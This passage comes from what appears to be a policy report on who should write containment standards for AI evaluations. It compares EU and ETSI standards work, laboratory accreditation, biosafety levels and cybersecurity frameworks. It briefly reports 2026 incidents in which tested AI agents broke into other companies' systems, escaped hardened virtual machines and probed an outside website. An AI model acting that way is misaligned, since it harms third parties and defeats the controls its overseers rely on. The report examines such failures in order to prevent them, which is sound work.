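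In the meantime the EU changed the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The regulation took effect on 27 July and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. A legislature that required testers to follow an unfinished containment standard could also have to postpone its requirement.

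Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the committee being one of the largest and most diverse in memory, and partly to the regulator wanting standards in areas with no established state of the art. A containment project could avoid the first problem by keeping its scope narrow. The second problem mainly affects rules on monitoring.

Borrowing an existing standard didn't work either. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet the Act's quality management requirement and rejected it because "risk" means different things in the two texts. Broadly, the ISO text covers risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers harm to people. Drafters of a containment standard could make the same mistake by focusing on risks to the testing firm. That firm might reasonably consider a small chance of an agent breaking into another company's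 database acceptable to its business, but the other company would disagree.

The Ombudsman case began when Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominated the AI committee. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing the committee's own questionnaire. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and an independent expert could be a consultant with corporate clients.

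Public money has helped groups other than large companies take part in standards work. The EU gives about €4.2 million a year to four organisations representing consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses, for all their standards work. The small-business organisation leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation mostly observes. A government that wanted small evaluators on a containment committee could fund them in the same way, and would need far fewer participants.

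Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own advisers. The Commission refused because such rules would exclude AI providers and their expertise. Losing that expertise would be worse for containment, where experts are scarcer, so requiring experts to disclose conflicts would be more practical than excluding them. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), published on 25 November, found no maladministration but urged the Commission to push standards bodies towards more openness.

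None of this gives containment standards legal effect yet. The Commission's request for standards covers high-risk systems, while the EU relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission would have to issue a new request before anyone could gain a presumption of compliance by following a containment standard.

### Faster routes

A committee can also publish something less than a full standard. ISO and IEC let it release a working group's final draft as a technical specification or a publicly available specification (PAS). A PAS needs only a simple majority of the committee's voting members and is meant to be temporary. A workshop agreement is quicker still, because interested organisations meet, agree on a text and publish it through the standards body without any national vote. A contract can cite any of these documents, so a developer could require its suppliers to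 follow one before the full standard is ready.

The drawback is a narrower agreement. If only the large developers and Irregular came to the workshop, the result would be a consortium text published under a better-known organisation's name.

BSI has its own kind of PAS, which an outside sponsor can commission. In 2020 it published one on the safety of automated vehicle trials, with backing from a British government unit. Rather like a containment standard, it had to address how to test a machine that may misbehave without hurting people who never agreed to take part.

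The UK has also turned government advice on AI security into a formal standard through ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. ETSI (2026) reports that it has more than 900 member organisations, and companies can join it directly. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. On the same day, the government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) announced that ETSI would base a technical specification on the first document, and gave the specification's number.

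ETSI completed that specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), in April. A draft European standard followed in September. ETSI saved time by combining the public enquiry with the vote of national standards bodies, and adopted the standard on 8 December.

| Text | Counting from | Counting to | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETSI technical specification | UK code published, 31 January 2025 | Completed, 15 April 2025 | 74 |
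| ETSI European standard | UK code published, 31 January 2025 | Adopted, 8 December 2025 | 311 |
| EN 18286 | Public enquiry opened, 30 October 2025 | Legal effect, 14 October 2026 | 349 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Public comments closed, 2 January 2023 | Published, 18 December 2023 | 350 |

The ETSI figures make the process look faster than it was, because the British government had done much of the work beforehand. It had consulted on the code from May to August 2024, and the code built on guidelines that the NCSC published in November 2023. Counting from those guidelines, the European standard took just over two years. Still, the figures show that a standards body can move quickly when it starts with a text that has broad support. If someone had submitted the American practices of October 2026 to ETSI and ETSI had worked at the same pace, a technical specification would be due around the end of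 December and a European standard in August 2027.

The 13 principles came through the procedure almost word for word, but the status of the reference documents changed. The April specification listed 21 documents as "necessary" for applying it, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and publications from Google and Amazon. By December all 21 had become optional background, so OpenAI's safety policy was no longer listed as something its rivals needed to follow a European standard.

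The text addresses the wrong danger for a containment standard, because it is mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers, such as people who tamper with training data. The British code does require separate environments for development and tuning, but the stated reason is to keep training data where it belongs. It also requires developers to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems and to check their suppliers, which would both have been useful advice for OpenAI and Anthropic. But a tester could follow all of it and still give an agent an open connection if the test design called for one.

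ETSI had adopted this standard before the oldest known breach, in January 2026. It has announced a follow-up report on generative AI, whose listed topics are deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright and do not include containing agents during tests.

### What accrediting AI evaluators would establish

Another possibility is to use a standard that testing laboratories already know, ISO/IEC 17025, which sets out what makes a laboratory competent, whether it tests drinking water or steel. A laboratory applies to an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, whose assessors question the staff, watch them carry out tests and go through the records. If the laboratory passes, the body accredits it for specific tests and returns regularly to check. In security testing, a NIST programme already uses this standard to accredit laboratories that test encryption products.

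Accreditation might well have caught the fault at Irregular. The standard requires a laboratory to ensure that it and its customer have defined, documented and understood what the customer wants, and Anthropic blamed its incidents on a misunderstanding about this. A laboratory must also monitor and record the conditions its method specifies, so if the method called for an offline machine, somebody would have had to check that it was offline and record the result. An assessor would probably have questioned the Kimi K3 score as well.

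The agents in AISI's July test had internet access by design, and an accredited laboratory could have run the same test without breaking any rule about test conditions. The rules in ISO/IEC 17025 are meant to keep the surroundings from affecting the result. The standard has few requirements for containment, which protects the surroundings from the thing under test, beyond whatever the law or the customer demands. An in-house laboratory can be accredited for its tests, but that accreditation would not have covered the first stage of OpenAI's failure, which happened during training.

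Confidentiality rules could even make notification harder, because an accredited laboratory must keep what it learns about a customer private unless the law or the contract allows disclosure. Under those rules, Irregular would have had a formal reason to stay quiet about Google for as long as it did. Contracts could solve this by giving the laboratory permission in advance to warn victims and other customers.

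Assessors would also struggle to check the tests themselves. A water laboratory can test its accuracy on a sample containing a known amount of lead, but nobody can supply a frontier model whose hacking ability is already known. An assessor could confirm that an evaluator follows its own method consistently, but would find it much harder to confirm that the method measures the right thing.

Containment is relatively easy to check, because an assessor can watch someone attempt a forbidden connection. Accreditation bodies often add requirements for a particular field to the general ones, so a short set of containment requirements could become a condition of accreditation for dangerous-capability tests, though someone would still have to write it. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have a separate ISO standard for managing biological risk, because standards for testing competence were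 not meant to cover it.

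## What do biosafety levels show about who should write containment rules?

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have worked under graded containment rules for about fifty years. Practicing scientists drafted the first principles, government agencies wrote most of the later rules, and ISO was the last of the three to contribute. The agencies also ran their own laboratories, some of which broke the rules.

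### The four levels

A biosafety level is a set of precautions covering how staff work, what equipment protects them and how the building is constructed. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, the level depends mainly on how easily the microbe infects people, how ill it makes them, how readily it spreads and what the work involves. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below. The precautions in the table come mainly from CDC's lesson and two university summaries, the University of Richmond's *BSL designations* and CSUSB's *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents*.

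| Level | Example | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A harmless strain of *E. coli* | Open bench, coats and gloves as needed, a door between the laboratory and the rest of the building |
| 2 | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Restricted access behind self-closing doors, coats and gloves, ventilated safety cabinets for many tasks |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of doors, work inside safety cabinets, respirators where needed |
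| 4 | Ebola virus | Gas-tight cabinets or air-supplied full-body suits, a shower on the way out, a separate building or isolated zone with its own air supply |

A biosafety level depends on both the microbe and the work planned with it. For example, staff can prepare a tuberculosis patient's sample for the microscope at level 2, but they need level 3 to grow the bacteria. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, outlines the usual procedure, in which a supervisor identifies the hazards of the microbe, then the hazards of the planned work, and then chooses a level. A separate scale of four risk groups classifies the microbes alone, and Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes it as only one input to the assessment.

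The same distinction would help with AI, because a quiz and a simulated attack need very different containment even when the model is the same. Developers' capability thresholds resemble risk groups in that they classify the model, whereas a containment standard has to classify the test.

### From a pause to a manual

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that many of them had less experience of biological risks than microbiologists did. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international conference could assess the dangers, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

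The conference met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Individual scientists organised it (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), though lawyers, physicians and journalists also attended. It adopted two principles: researchers should build containment into an experiment's design, and they should match the strength of the containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants knew their estimates were rough. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, they expected to rely on intuition at first and revise the containment as they learned more.

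The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, set up an advisory committee in 1974. NIH published guidelines for recombinant DNA work in June 1976, and by 1979 NIH and CDC had a framework with four safety levels, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The levels also drew on an older CDC scheme that sorted microbes into four hazard classes.

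In 1984 the two agencies published *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual covering infectious microbes in general. They had far more accident data than anyone has for AI tests. One survey, cited in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, had counted 3,921 laboratory infections by 1976, about 4% of them fatal.

The manual has always been advisory. After a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by mail in 1995, the federal government set binding rules on who could ship and receive the most dangerous microbes, known as select agents. Congress extended the rules to cover possession after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001.

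| Step | Author | Date | Time since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call for a pause | A group of scientists | July 1974 | |
| Asilomar principles | A scientific conference | February 1975 | 7 months |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | NIH | June 1976 | 16 months |
| Biosafety manual | CDC and NIH | 1984 | About 8 years |
| Binding rules on transfers of select agents | Congress and CDC | 1997 | About 13 years |
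| Law on possessing them | Congress | 2002 | About 5 years |

NIH issued its guidelines 23 months after the scientists' warning, while the American practices on AI took about twelve weeks. Slow drafting does less harm when the dangerous work has stopped, and the biologists had stopped the riskiest experiments first. After February 1975 they also had Asilomar's provisional advice to work under. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI separately paused some of their work, but they didn't wait for a common rule before resuming.

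The biologists also had less money at stake. Herbert Boyer, one of the scientists who signed the 1974 appeal, co-founded Genentech, an early biotechnology company, in April 1976, two months before NIH published its guidelines. A voluntary pause would have been much harder to arrange if the question had come up five years later, and AI developers already have far more money at stake than biologists would have had then.

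### Rules attached to grants

NIH enforced its guidelines without a new law by making them a condition of its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the required approval. He lost several federal grants and resigned as head of his department.

Most of the supervision is local. Every institution under the guidelines must have a biosafety committee with at least five members, including two outsiders who represent the surrounding community. The committee reviews the riskier experiments before they begin. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to post online the minutes of meetings held since June 2025 and to report significant accidents and violations within 30 days. If someone may have been exposed in a level 3 or level 4 laboratory, the institution must tell NIH immediately.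 AI testing has no comparable deadline, so Google could wait weeks before telling the public about its model's break-ins.

Local committees can also do little or no work. In 2004, 28 years after the guidelines came out, a watchdog group called the Sunshine Project asked several hundred of them for their minutes. Many had none to send, and some had apparently never met. Publishing minutes by default makes inactive committees easier to spot and costs very little.

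The larger weakness is that a funding condition doesn't bind anyone who can do without the funds. A company with no NIH support could ignore the guidelines, although many chose to follow them. Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, asks whether comparable biological risks get comparable oversight wherever they occur. In the United States they clearly don't. In December 2022 a local code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed private laboratory that no federal biosafety inspector had been looking for, with vials labelled as some twenty infectious agents.

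In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made NIH's guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA work in the city, regardless of who funded it. It acted on the advice of a panel of residents who were not experts in the field. Biotechnology companies still came to Cambridge, and some executives later said that clear rules had made it easier to settle there. The city council did not need to write its own technical standard because a competent agency had already published one.

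A government AI institute that copied NIH's guidelines could not enforce them by withholding grants, as NIH does, because the leading developers are funded by investment and sales. NIH's guidelines don't cover the small part of American biology that does without its funding. In AI, the same gap would include almost every organisation that trains a frontier model.

### Regulators with laboratories of their own

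CDC helps write the manual and runs the Federal Select Agent Program jointly with the agriculture department's inspection service. It also has its own high-containment laboratories. In June 2014, staff at one in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a procedure that was supposed to kill them, then passed the material to colleagues in lower-level laboratories, who handled it without the protection that live anthrax requires. About a week later, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a plate that should have been sterile. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, but none fell ill.

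On 11 July CDC announced that it had halted shipments of high-hazard material, as Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports. That same month a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on NIH's campus. These events embarrassed both of the agencies that publish the manual.

The anthrax accident closely resembles what happened with Irregular's machines. CDC's staff believed that the bacteria were dead, just as Anthropic believed that the machines were offline, and in both cases nobody had adequately checked before the work went ahead. About two and a half years after the anthrax accident, a January 2017 rule required a validated procedure for killing select agents and a signed certificate to go with the material. By then the US Army had found that one of its sites had been sending out live anthrax as dead for roughly a decade, to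 nearly 200 laboratories. The obvious AI equivalent would be a signed certificate that the sandbox is offline, and that rule should take less time to write.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned about laboratory oversight before these accidents. Its 2009 review found that no agency was responsible for safety in all high-containment laboratories or knew how many there were. In 2013 it added that a lack of national standards was making weak oversight worse (Research Professional News, 2013). GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, a later testimony, summarises the earlier findings that even where federal oversight existed, it was "duplicative, fragmented, and dependent on self-policing". In 2016 GAO found that the select agent programme had no consistent written criteria for handling incidents in which supposedly dead microbes turned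 out to be alive.

GAO also objected to the programme's structure because it let some agencies oversee their own laboratories, a possible conflict of interest. The programme covered 276 laboratories, according to The Scientist. CDC and the agriculture department had partly dealt with the conflict by inspecting each other's laboratories, and the agriculture department's inspectors investigated the anthrax accident. That is better than self-inspection, but the two agencies are not very independent of each other because they are partners in the same programme.

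These audits of procedure don't establish that a laboratory has more accidents when its owner is also its regulator, and that would be hard to find out without a full national count of laboratory infections. GAO contrasted the American system with Britain's, where a new high-containment laboratory needs approval from a central body, according to The Scientist. But Britain had a similar conflict of interest. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The ministry that licensed and inspected the site was also a major funder of the research institute there, and the parties had been arguing over who should pay to repair the drains. An official review recommended moving inspection to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, which had no such stake.

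AISI tests models and may help to write the rules for testing them. The Pirbright remedy, outside inspection, looks more useful here than disqualifying AISI from writing the rules. CDC's scientists needed an inspector from outside the agency, but they knew more about handling anthrax than almost anyone else, and a manual written without them would have been worse.

### What Washington changed in 2025 and 2026

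In May 2025 a presidential order gave officials 120 days to replace the government's policy on high-risk biological research, but they took almost fifteen months. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described the new policy, issued on 28 July 2026, as the first explicit government-wide ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means work that makes a pathogen more harmful. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared that vague wording would cause confusion. The ban covers federally funded work. The 2025 order had also asked for a strategy on research without federal money, so the government had at least recognized that old gap.

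NIH is separately replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines. It released a draft on 19 August 2026, and comments closed two months later. NIH planned to publish the final version in the autumn (NIH, 2026), but apparently hadn't by early December.

The draft would extend the rules to natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease). For about fifty years, NIH's guidelines have covered only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, because that was what alarmed people in 1974. CDC's manual covered natural pathogens, but only as advice. A containment rule drafted after the AI failures of 2026 could easily stay limited to cyber tests in the same way, because those were the ones that went wrong. Such a rule would not cover the agents that probed Epoch AI's website in October, which came from an alignment test.

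The draft's rules on who may lower the level of containment would transfer best to AI. At present, a local committee must get NIH's approval for any reduction. NIH (2026) proposes letting the committee decide alone for microbes of moderate risk. For the two highest risk groups, NIH would have to approve the first request, and local committees could then approve the same reduction for agents that NIH had already cleared. Institutions would also have to post every incident report on a public website, including minor ones that they needn't send to NIH.

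The example rule for AI lets a named person approve outbound internet access, but doesn't specify whether that person works for the organisation running the test. AI rules could divide the decision by hazard, following the approach in NIH's draft. A tester could approve a route to one download site internally, while the first request to put a new frontier model on the open internet with its filters off would go to an outside body. If that body agreed, later tests of the same kind wouldn't need its approval. For AI, though, such a clearance should lapse when a stronger model arrives, or it will go out of date, as AISI's did.

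### Away from fixed levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) has published its own laboratory manual since 1983. The fourth edition, in 2020, moved away from fixed levels. In a draft of that edition, WHO explained that the old scheme had led people to assume that a microbe's risk group automatically determined the laboratory's level, when the actual risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. The new edition starts from a risk assessment. It sets core requirements for every laboratory, adds heightened controls where the assessment shows they are needed, and reserves maximum containment for the most dangerous work.

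CDC and NIH kept the four levels but also moved toward risk assessment. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* makes "protocol-driven risk assessment" its core principle, on the grounds that no single document can identify every combination of risks and precautions.

Risk assessment requires more of the people who carry it out than following fixed rules does. A national laboratory has biosafety professionals to do it, but a testing firm with three days before a model's release may have only one tired engineer, under pressure from a customer. A fixed minimum is harder to negotiate away in those circumstances. WHO kept core requirements for every laboratory, and a standard for AI tests would probably need a similar minimum, such as proof that the forbidden connection fails, with risk assessment used to decide what to add.

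Anthropic has gone through much the same change in far less time. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) introduced AI Safety Levels, "modeled loosely" on biosafety levels. Level 1 covered systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic put off defining level 4 until its models were closer to reaching it.

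Each of these levels paired a set of model abilities with "containment measures" and rules for releasing the model. Despite their name, the levels don't grade test environments. Anthropic counted a model escaping during internal use as a containment risk, but the measures it listed mostly protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A developer could have taken these measures and still connected a test machine to the internet by mistake.

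By July 2026 Anthropic used the levels only to describe protections on existing models. For future models, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and instead asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. The company, which wrote the first such policy, thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, and suggests that standards bodies or auditors could do this voluntarily in the meantime.

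Rules that one company writes can spread to other companies and into law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's and says these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. That would be an argument for letting a developer write the first draft of a containment standard, as long as someone else edits it.

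ISO's contribution to biosafety came much later. In 2008 a European workshop agreement set out how a laboratory should manage biological risks, and institutions began using it. In May 2016 ISO dropped one attempt to turn the agreement into an international standard. On 12 November 2019 it published ISO 35001, which derives from the same agreement, and in November 2025 it marked that standard for revision.

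ISO 35001 covers management, such as who is responsible for biological risks and how the organisation reviews its performance, and doesn't replace the biosafety levels. Laboratories that wanted this kind of guidance before the standard was published could use the workshop agreement. An AI workshop agreement could fill the same role, but its technical parts would be out of date after eleven years.

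### How far the comparison goes

Graded precautions and local review would both work for AI tests. Before AISI's July test, a committee with two outside members might have asked what the agents needed from the internet and what stopped them from contacting strangers. Such a committee could review the few designs behind thousands of simulations, though not every simulation.

Asilomar also recommended both physical barriers, such as cabinets, and biological barriers, such as microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Safeguards trained into a model are roughly the AI counterpart of the biological barriers, so a test with those safeguards off has one fewer kind of barrier than Asilomar recommended.

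The comparison is weaker when it comes to identifying the hazard. A laboratory supervisor can look up tuberculosis before choosing a level, but evaluators test an AI model to find out how dangerous it is. Anthropic saw this problem in 2023, when it noted that its higher levels described systems nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist. When a microbe's hazard is uncertain but it is closely related to one that requires level 4, laboratories handle it at level 4 until there is enough data to reassign it. Evaluators could likewise start each new frontier model in the strictest environment and relax the restrictions after the first results, though those restrictions would make some early tests underestimate what the model can do.

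A virus can get through a gap in a glove, but it doesn't search for one or plan a way around an air filter, and a suit that stops Ebola this year will stop it next year. OpenAI's strongest models, by contrast, found ways out of hardened virtual machines when the company asked them to try. A list of approved equipment is therefore much less useful in AI than in biology. Whoever writes the standard has to require a new attack on the barriers using each new model, and someone with access to that model has to carry it out.

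The American biosafety manual also changes slowly. Potts, in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, says it is revised "as needed", with no continuous review. The fifth edition was finished in 2009, work on the sixth began in mid-2015, and it appeared in 2020. Consultation caused part of the delay. More than 200 people had contributed to the fifth edition, yet critics still complained that scientists had no chance to comment, according to the National Academies' *Workshop Discussion*, so the editors opened up the process. Eleven years between editions is tolerable when the hazard stays the same, as it does with tuberculosis. But Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. An agency could hardly consult 200 people each time, so the parts that need frequent revision would have to be short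 and sit outside the main text.

Weak containment rules hurt different people in biology and in AI testing, and this difference matters most for deciding who should write the rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* explains that biosafety rules began with researchers protecting themselves and only later grew to protect the public. A microbiologist who writes a weak rule may catch the disease, whereas an AI tester's weak rule harms others, such as a company like Hugging Face or a volunteer who maintains open-source software. Self-interest gave biologists a reason to write strong rules, which partly served the purpose of a conflict-of-interest policy. AI testers don't have that incentive, which is a good reason to give the likely victims a place on the drafting group.

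## What do cybersecurity frameworks show about who should write the rules?

Microbiologists wrote biosafety rules that they had to follow themselves. In cybersecurity, the organisation that writes a rule often doesn't have to follow it, and another may check compliance. Card companies wrote security rules for shops, and NIST has written rules for power companies, defence suppliers and makers of encryption products. All of these rules are at least ten years old, so there is some record of who complied and what happened when others didn't.

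| Rules | Author | First version | Who checks | Why organisations comply | Evidence of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | NIST, with industry | 2014, a year after the order | Nobody, unless a company arranges it | Choice, except for federal agencies | Surveys of use |
| PCI DSS | Five card companies | 2004, about three years after Visa's own programme | Outside assessors for large merchants; most small ones check themselves | Contracts with banks | Compliance rates and breach investigations |
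| NIST SP 800-171, later with CMMC | NIST wrote the requirements, the Pentagon the certification scheme | 2015, seven months after the public draft | Suppliers themselves; compulsory outside checks are suspended | Defence contracts and fraud law | Audits |
| FIPS 140 | NIST, now using an ISO/IEC text | 1994, with a testing programme from 1995 | Accredited laboratories, then government reviewers | Federal purchasing rules | Flaws found in testing |

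### A framework in twelve months

On 12 February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to lead work on a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. NIST asked the public for information two weeks later. According to the official notice in the Federal Register (2014), it then held open workshops and took comments on a draft for 45 days. There were five workshops, according to ICANNWiki, an encyclopaedia of internet governance. NIST released version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, according to its *6th Cybersecurity Framework Workshop*.

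The framework sorted security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and listed 98 outcomes under them, such as "network integrity is protected". Beside each outcome, NIST cited the passages in existing standards that explain how to achieve it. A company using the framework describes which outcomes it achieves now, chooses which ones it wants to achieve, and works on those it is missing.

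A presidential deadline helped NIST. NIST also had less to write than the document's length suggests, because the order called for what NIST described as a set of existing standards, guidelines and practices. People from industry knew those practices and could argue about them at the workshops. Companies also had little reason to fight over the framework, because it was voluntary and NIST can't fine anyone.

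A government body could use the same method to write containment rules on isolation, credentials and outbound access, since security teams have established practices for all three. The method would work less well for monitoring, where the testing firms are still working out what good practice is.

Revision took much longer than drafting. NIST released version 1.1 in April 2018 and version 2.0, which added a sixth function for governance, in February 2024. The framework could go four and then nearly six years without a revision because its outcomes are so general. A containment rule that general would do little good. AISI could have believed in July 2026 that it was protecting network integrity and still have opened the connection, because it considered the risk acceptable.

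Surveys show that many companies adopted the framework. In a 2016 survey for the security firm Tenable, two years after the framework came out, 29% of 338 American security professionals said their organisation used it. But using it could mean anything from reorganising a whole security department to listing the five functions in a presentation. Companies also set their own targets, so the framework has no minimum standard for them to fail. In February 2022 GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the agencies responsible for the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had determined the extent of adoption in only three. The framework's effect would be hard to judge even from a full count, because companies that adopt a voluntary framework probably cared more about security in the first place.

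### Card companies wrote rules for shops

In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB merged their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It has 12 main requirements for any business that handles card numbers. Two years later the five companies set up a council to maintain it.

The council writes the standard but doesn't enforce it. The card companies enforce it through their contracts with banks, and the banks through their contracts with merchants. A bank can pass on fines, raise a merchant's fees or stop processing its card payments, which few shops would survive. Visa requires merchants that handle more than six million Visa transactions a year to have an annual assessment, usually by an outside firm that the merchant chooses and pays. Most smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire.

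This consortium has real power, much like the power AI developers have over testing firms. But the card companies wrote these rules mainly for other people's systems, and retailers complained about that. In 2007 the National Retail Federation told the council that card companies' procedures made shops keep card numbers for up to 18 months in case a customer disputed a payment. It argued that shops would have much less to protect if the card companies dropped that requirement.

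AI developers could make the same mistake in a standard for their suppliers. They might require Irregular to recheck every test environment but leave out how they contribute to the problem themselves by expecting results in two or three days.

Compliance with PCI DSS tends to lapse between assessments. Verizon has published the share of organisations that met every requirement when its assessors first checked them, before they had fixed anything. The share fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019, then rose to 43.4% in 2020. Most of these organisations had presumably passed an assessment the year before. The figures cover only Verizon's clients, so they may not describe merchants in general, and they leave out the many small shops that only answer questionnaires.

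An assessor paid by the merchant also has a reason to be lenient. In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine assessment firms to explain how they worked, including how often they found a client non-compliant. It doesn't appear to have published what it learned, which is unfortunate because a very low failure rate could have been a sign of leniency.

### The Target breach

Target, an American retail chain, passed its PCI assessment in September 2013. On 12 November intruders got into its network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They reached the tills and, from 27 November, collected details of about 40 million payment cards. They also took personal information on up to 70 million customers. Target later put the cost at $292 million before insurance.

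Target had been certified as compliant with PCI DSS about two months before the intruders arrived. Either the assessor had missed something, the company had very quickly fallen out of compliance, or meeting the standard wasn't enough to prevent the breach. None of these explanations reflects well on certification. The last is at least plausible, because PCI DSS recommended that merchants separate their card systems from the rest of the network but didn't require it.

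Target also had software that detected the intrusion and raised alarms on 30 November, before most of the theft. Target's security staff decided that the activity didn't warrant immediate follow-up, much as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026. An assessor can easily confirm that a company has alarms, but to find out whether anyone will act on them, the assessor has to set one off without warning.

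No breach can count against PCI DSS if a breach is itself treated as proof that the company wasn't compliant. Defenders of the standard say that compliant companies don't get breached, and Verizon said in 2015 that in ten years of investigations it had never found a breached company that was fully compliant at the time. But investigators who know how the intruders got in will nearly always find some requirement that the company had neglected. Visa removed Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor that had passed its assessment, from its list of compliant companies after a huge breach came to light in January 2009.

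A containment standard would work better if assessors recorded, before each test, what they checked and what they found. If containment then failed, outsiders could see whether the tester had broken the rule or the rule had been too weak.

### Defence suppliers graded themselves

The Pentagon's suppliers hold drawings, technical data and other unclassified material that the government wants to protect. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, published in 2015, sets requirements for protecting such material. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon has made suppliers apply the publication's 110 requirements since 2016. For years, suppliers mostly assessed their own compliance.

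Suppliers reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, and the defence secretary asked for an audit, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019) by NDIA, a defence industry association. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found deficiencies at the nine contractors it assessed, including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and poor oversight of outside companies that protected a contractor's network boundary. Anthropic had a similar oversight problem with Irregular, whose machines it never checked.

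Nine is a small sample out of roughly 200,000 suppliers, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2023, the DoD inspector general still had enough material from audits and fraud investigations to publish a special report, *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information*.

Since late 2020, suppliers have had to give the Pentagon a score for their own compliance. Scores range from 110 down to −203, for a supplier that meets almost none of the requirements. In January 2021, MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the true figure was −142, but it didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a fraud case. The Pentagon couldn't have told from the score alone that anything was wrong,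 though one extreme case can't show how common inaccurate scores are.

A survey of 302 contractors in May 2026 suggests that suppliers doubt their own scores. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that the average score had risen from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their own figure fell from 89% to 65%. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services, so it benefits from such doubts. Still, outside assessments were due to become compulsory six months later, and contractors preparing for them may have been checking their answers closely for the first time.

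The Cyber AB (2026), the accreditation body for those assessments, had to meet the same 110 requirements, and it admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest that exists inside any organisation. The IT staff who do the self-assessment have to report the gaps to their bosses, who may see each gap as the staff's poor work. An engineer at a testing firm who finds an open connection two days before a model's release would face the same conflict.

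### What happened to outside certification

Congress told the Pentagon in December 2019 to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for its suppliers. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Suppliers with the least sensitive information assess themselves each year. Most of those with sensitive defence information would need a private firm approved by the Cyber AB to assess them every three years. Government staff assess suppliers at the top level.

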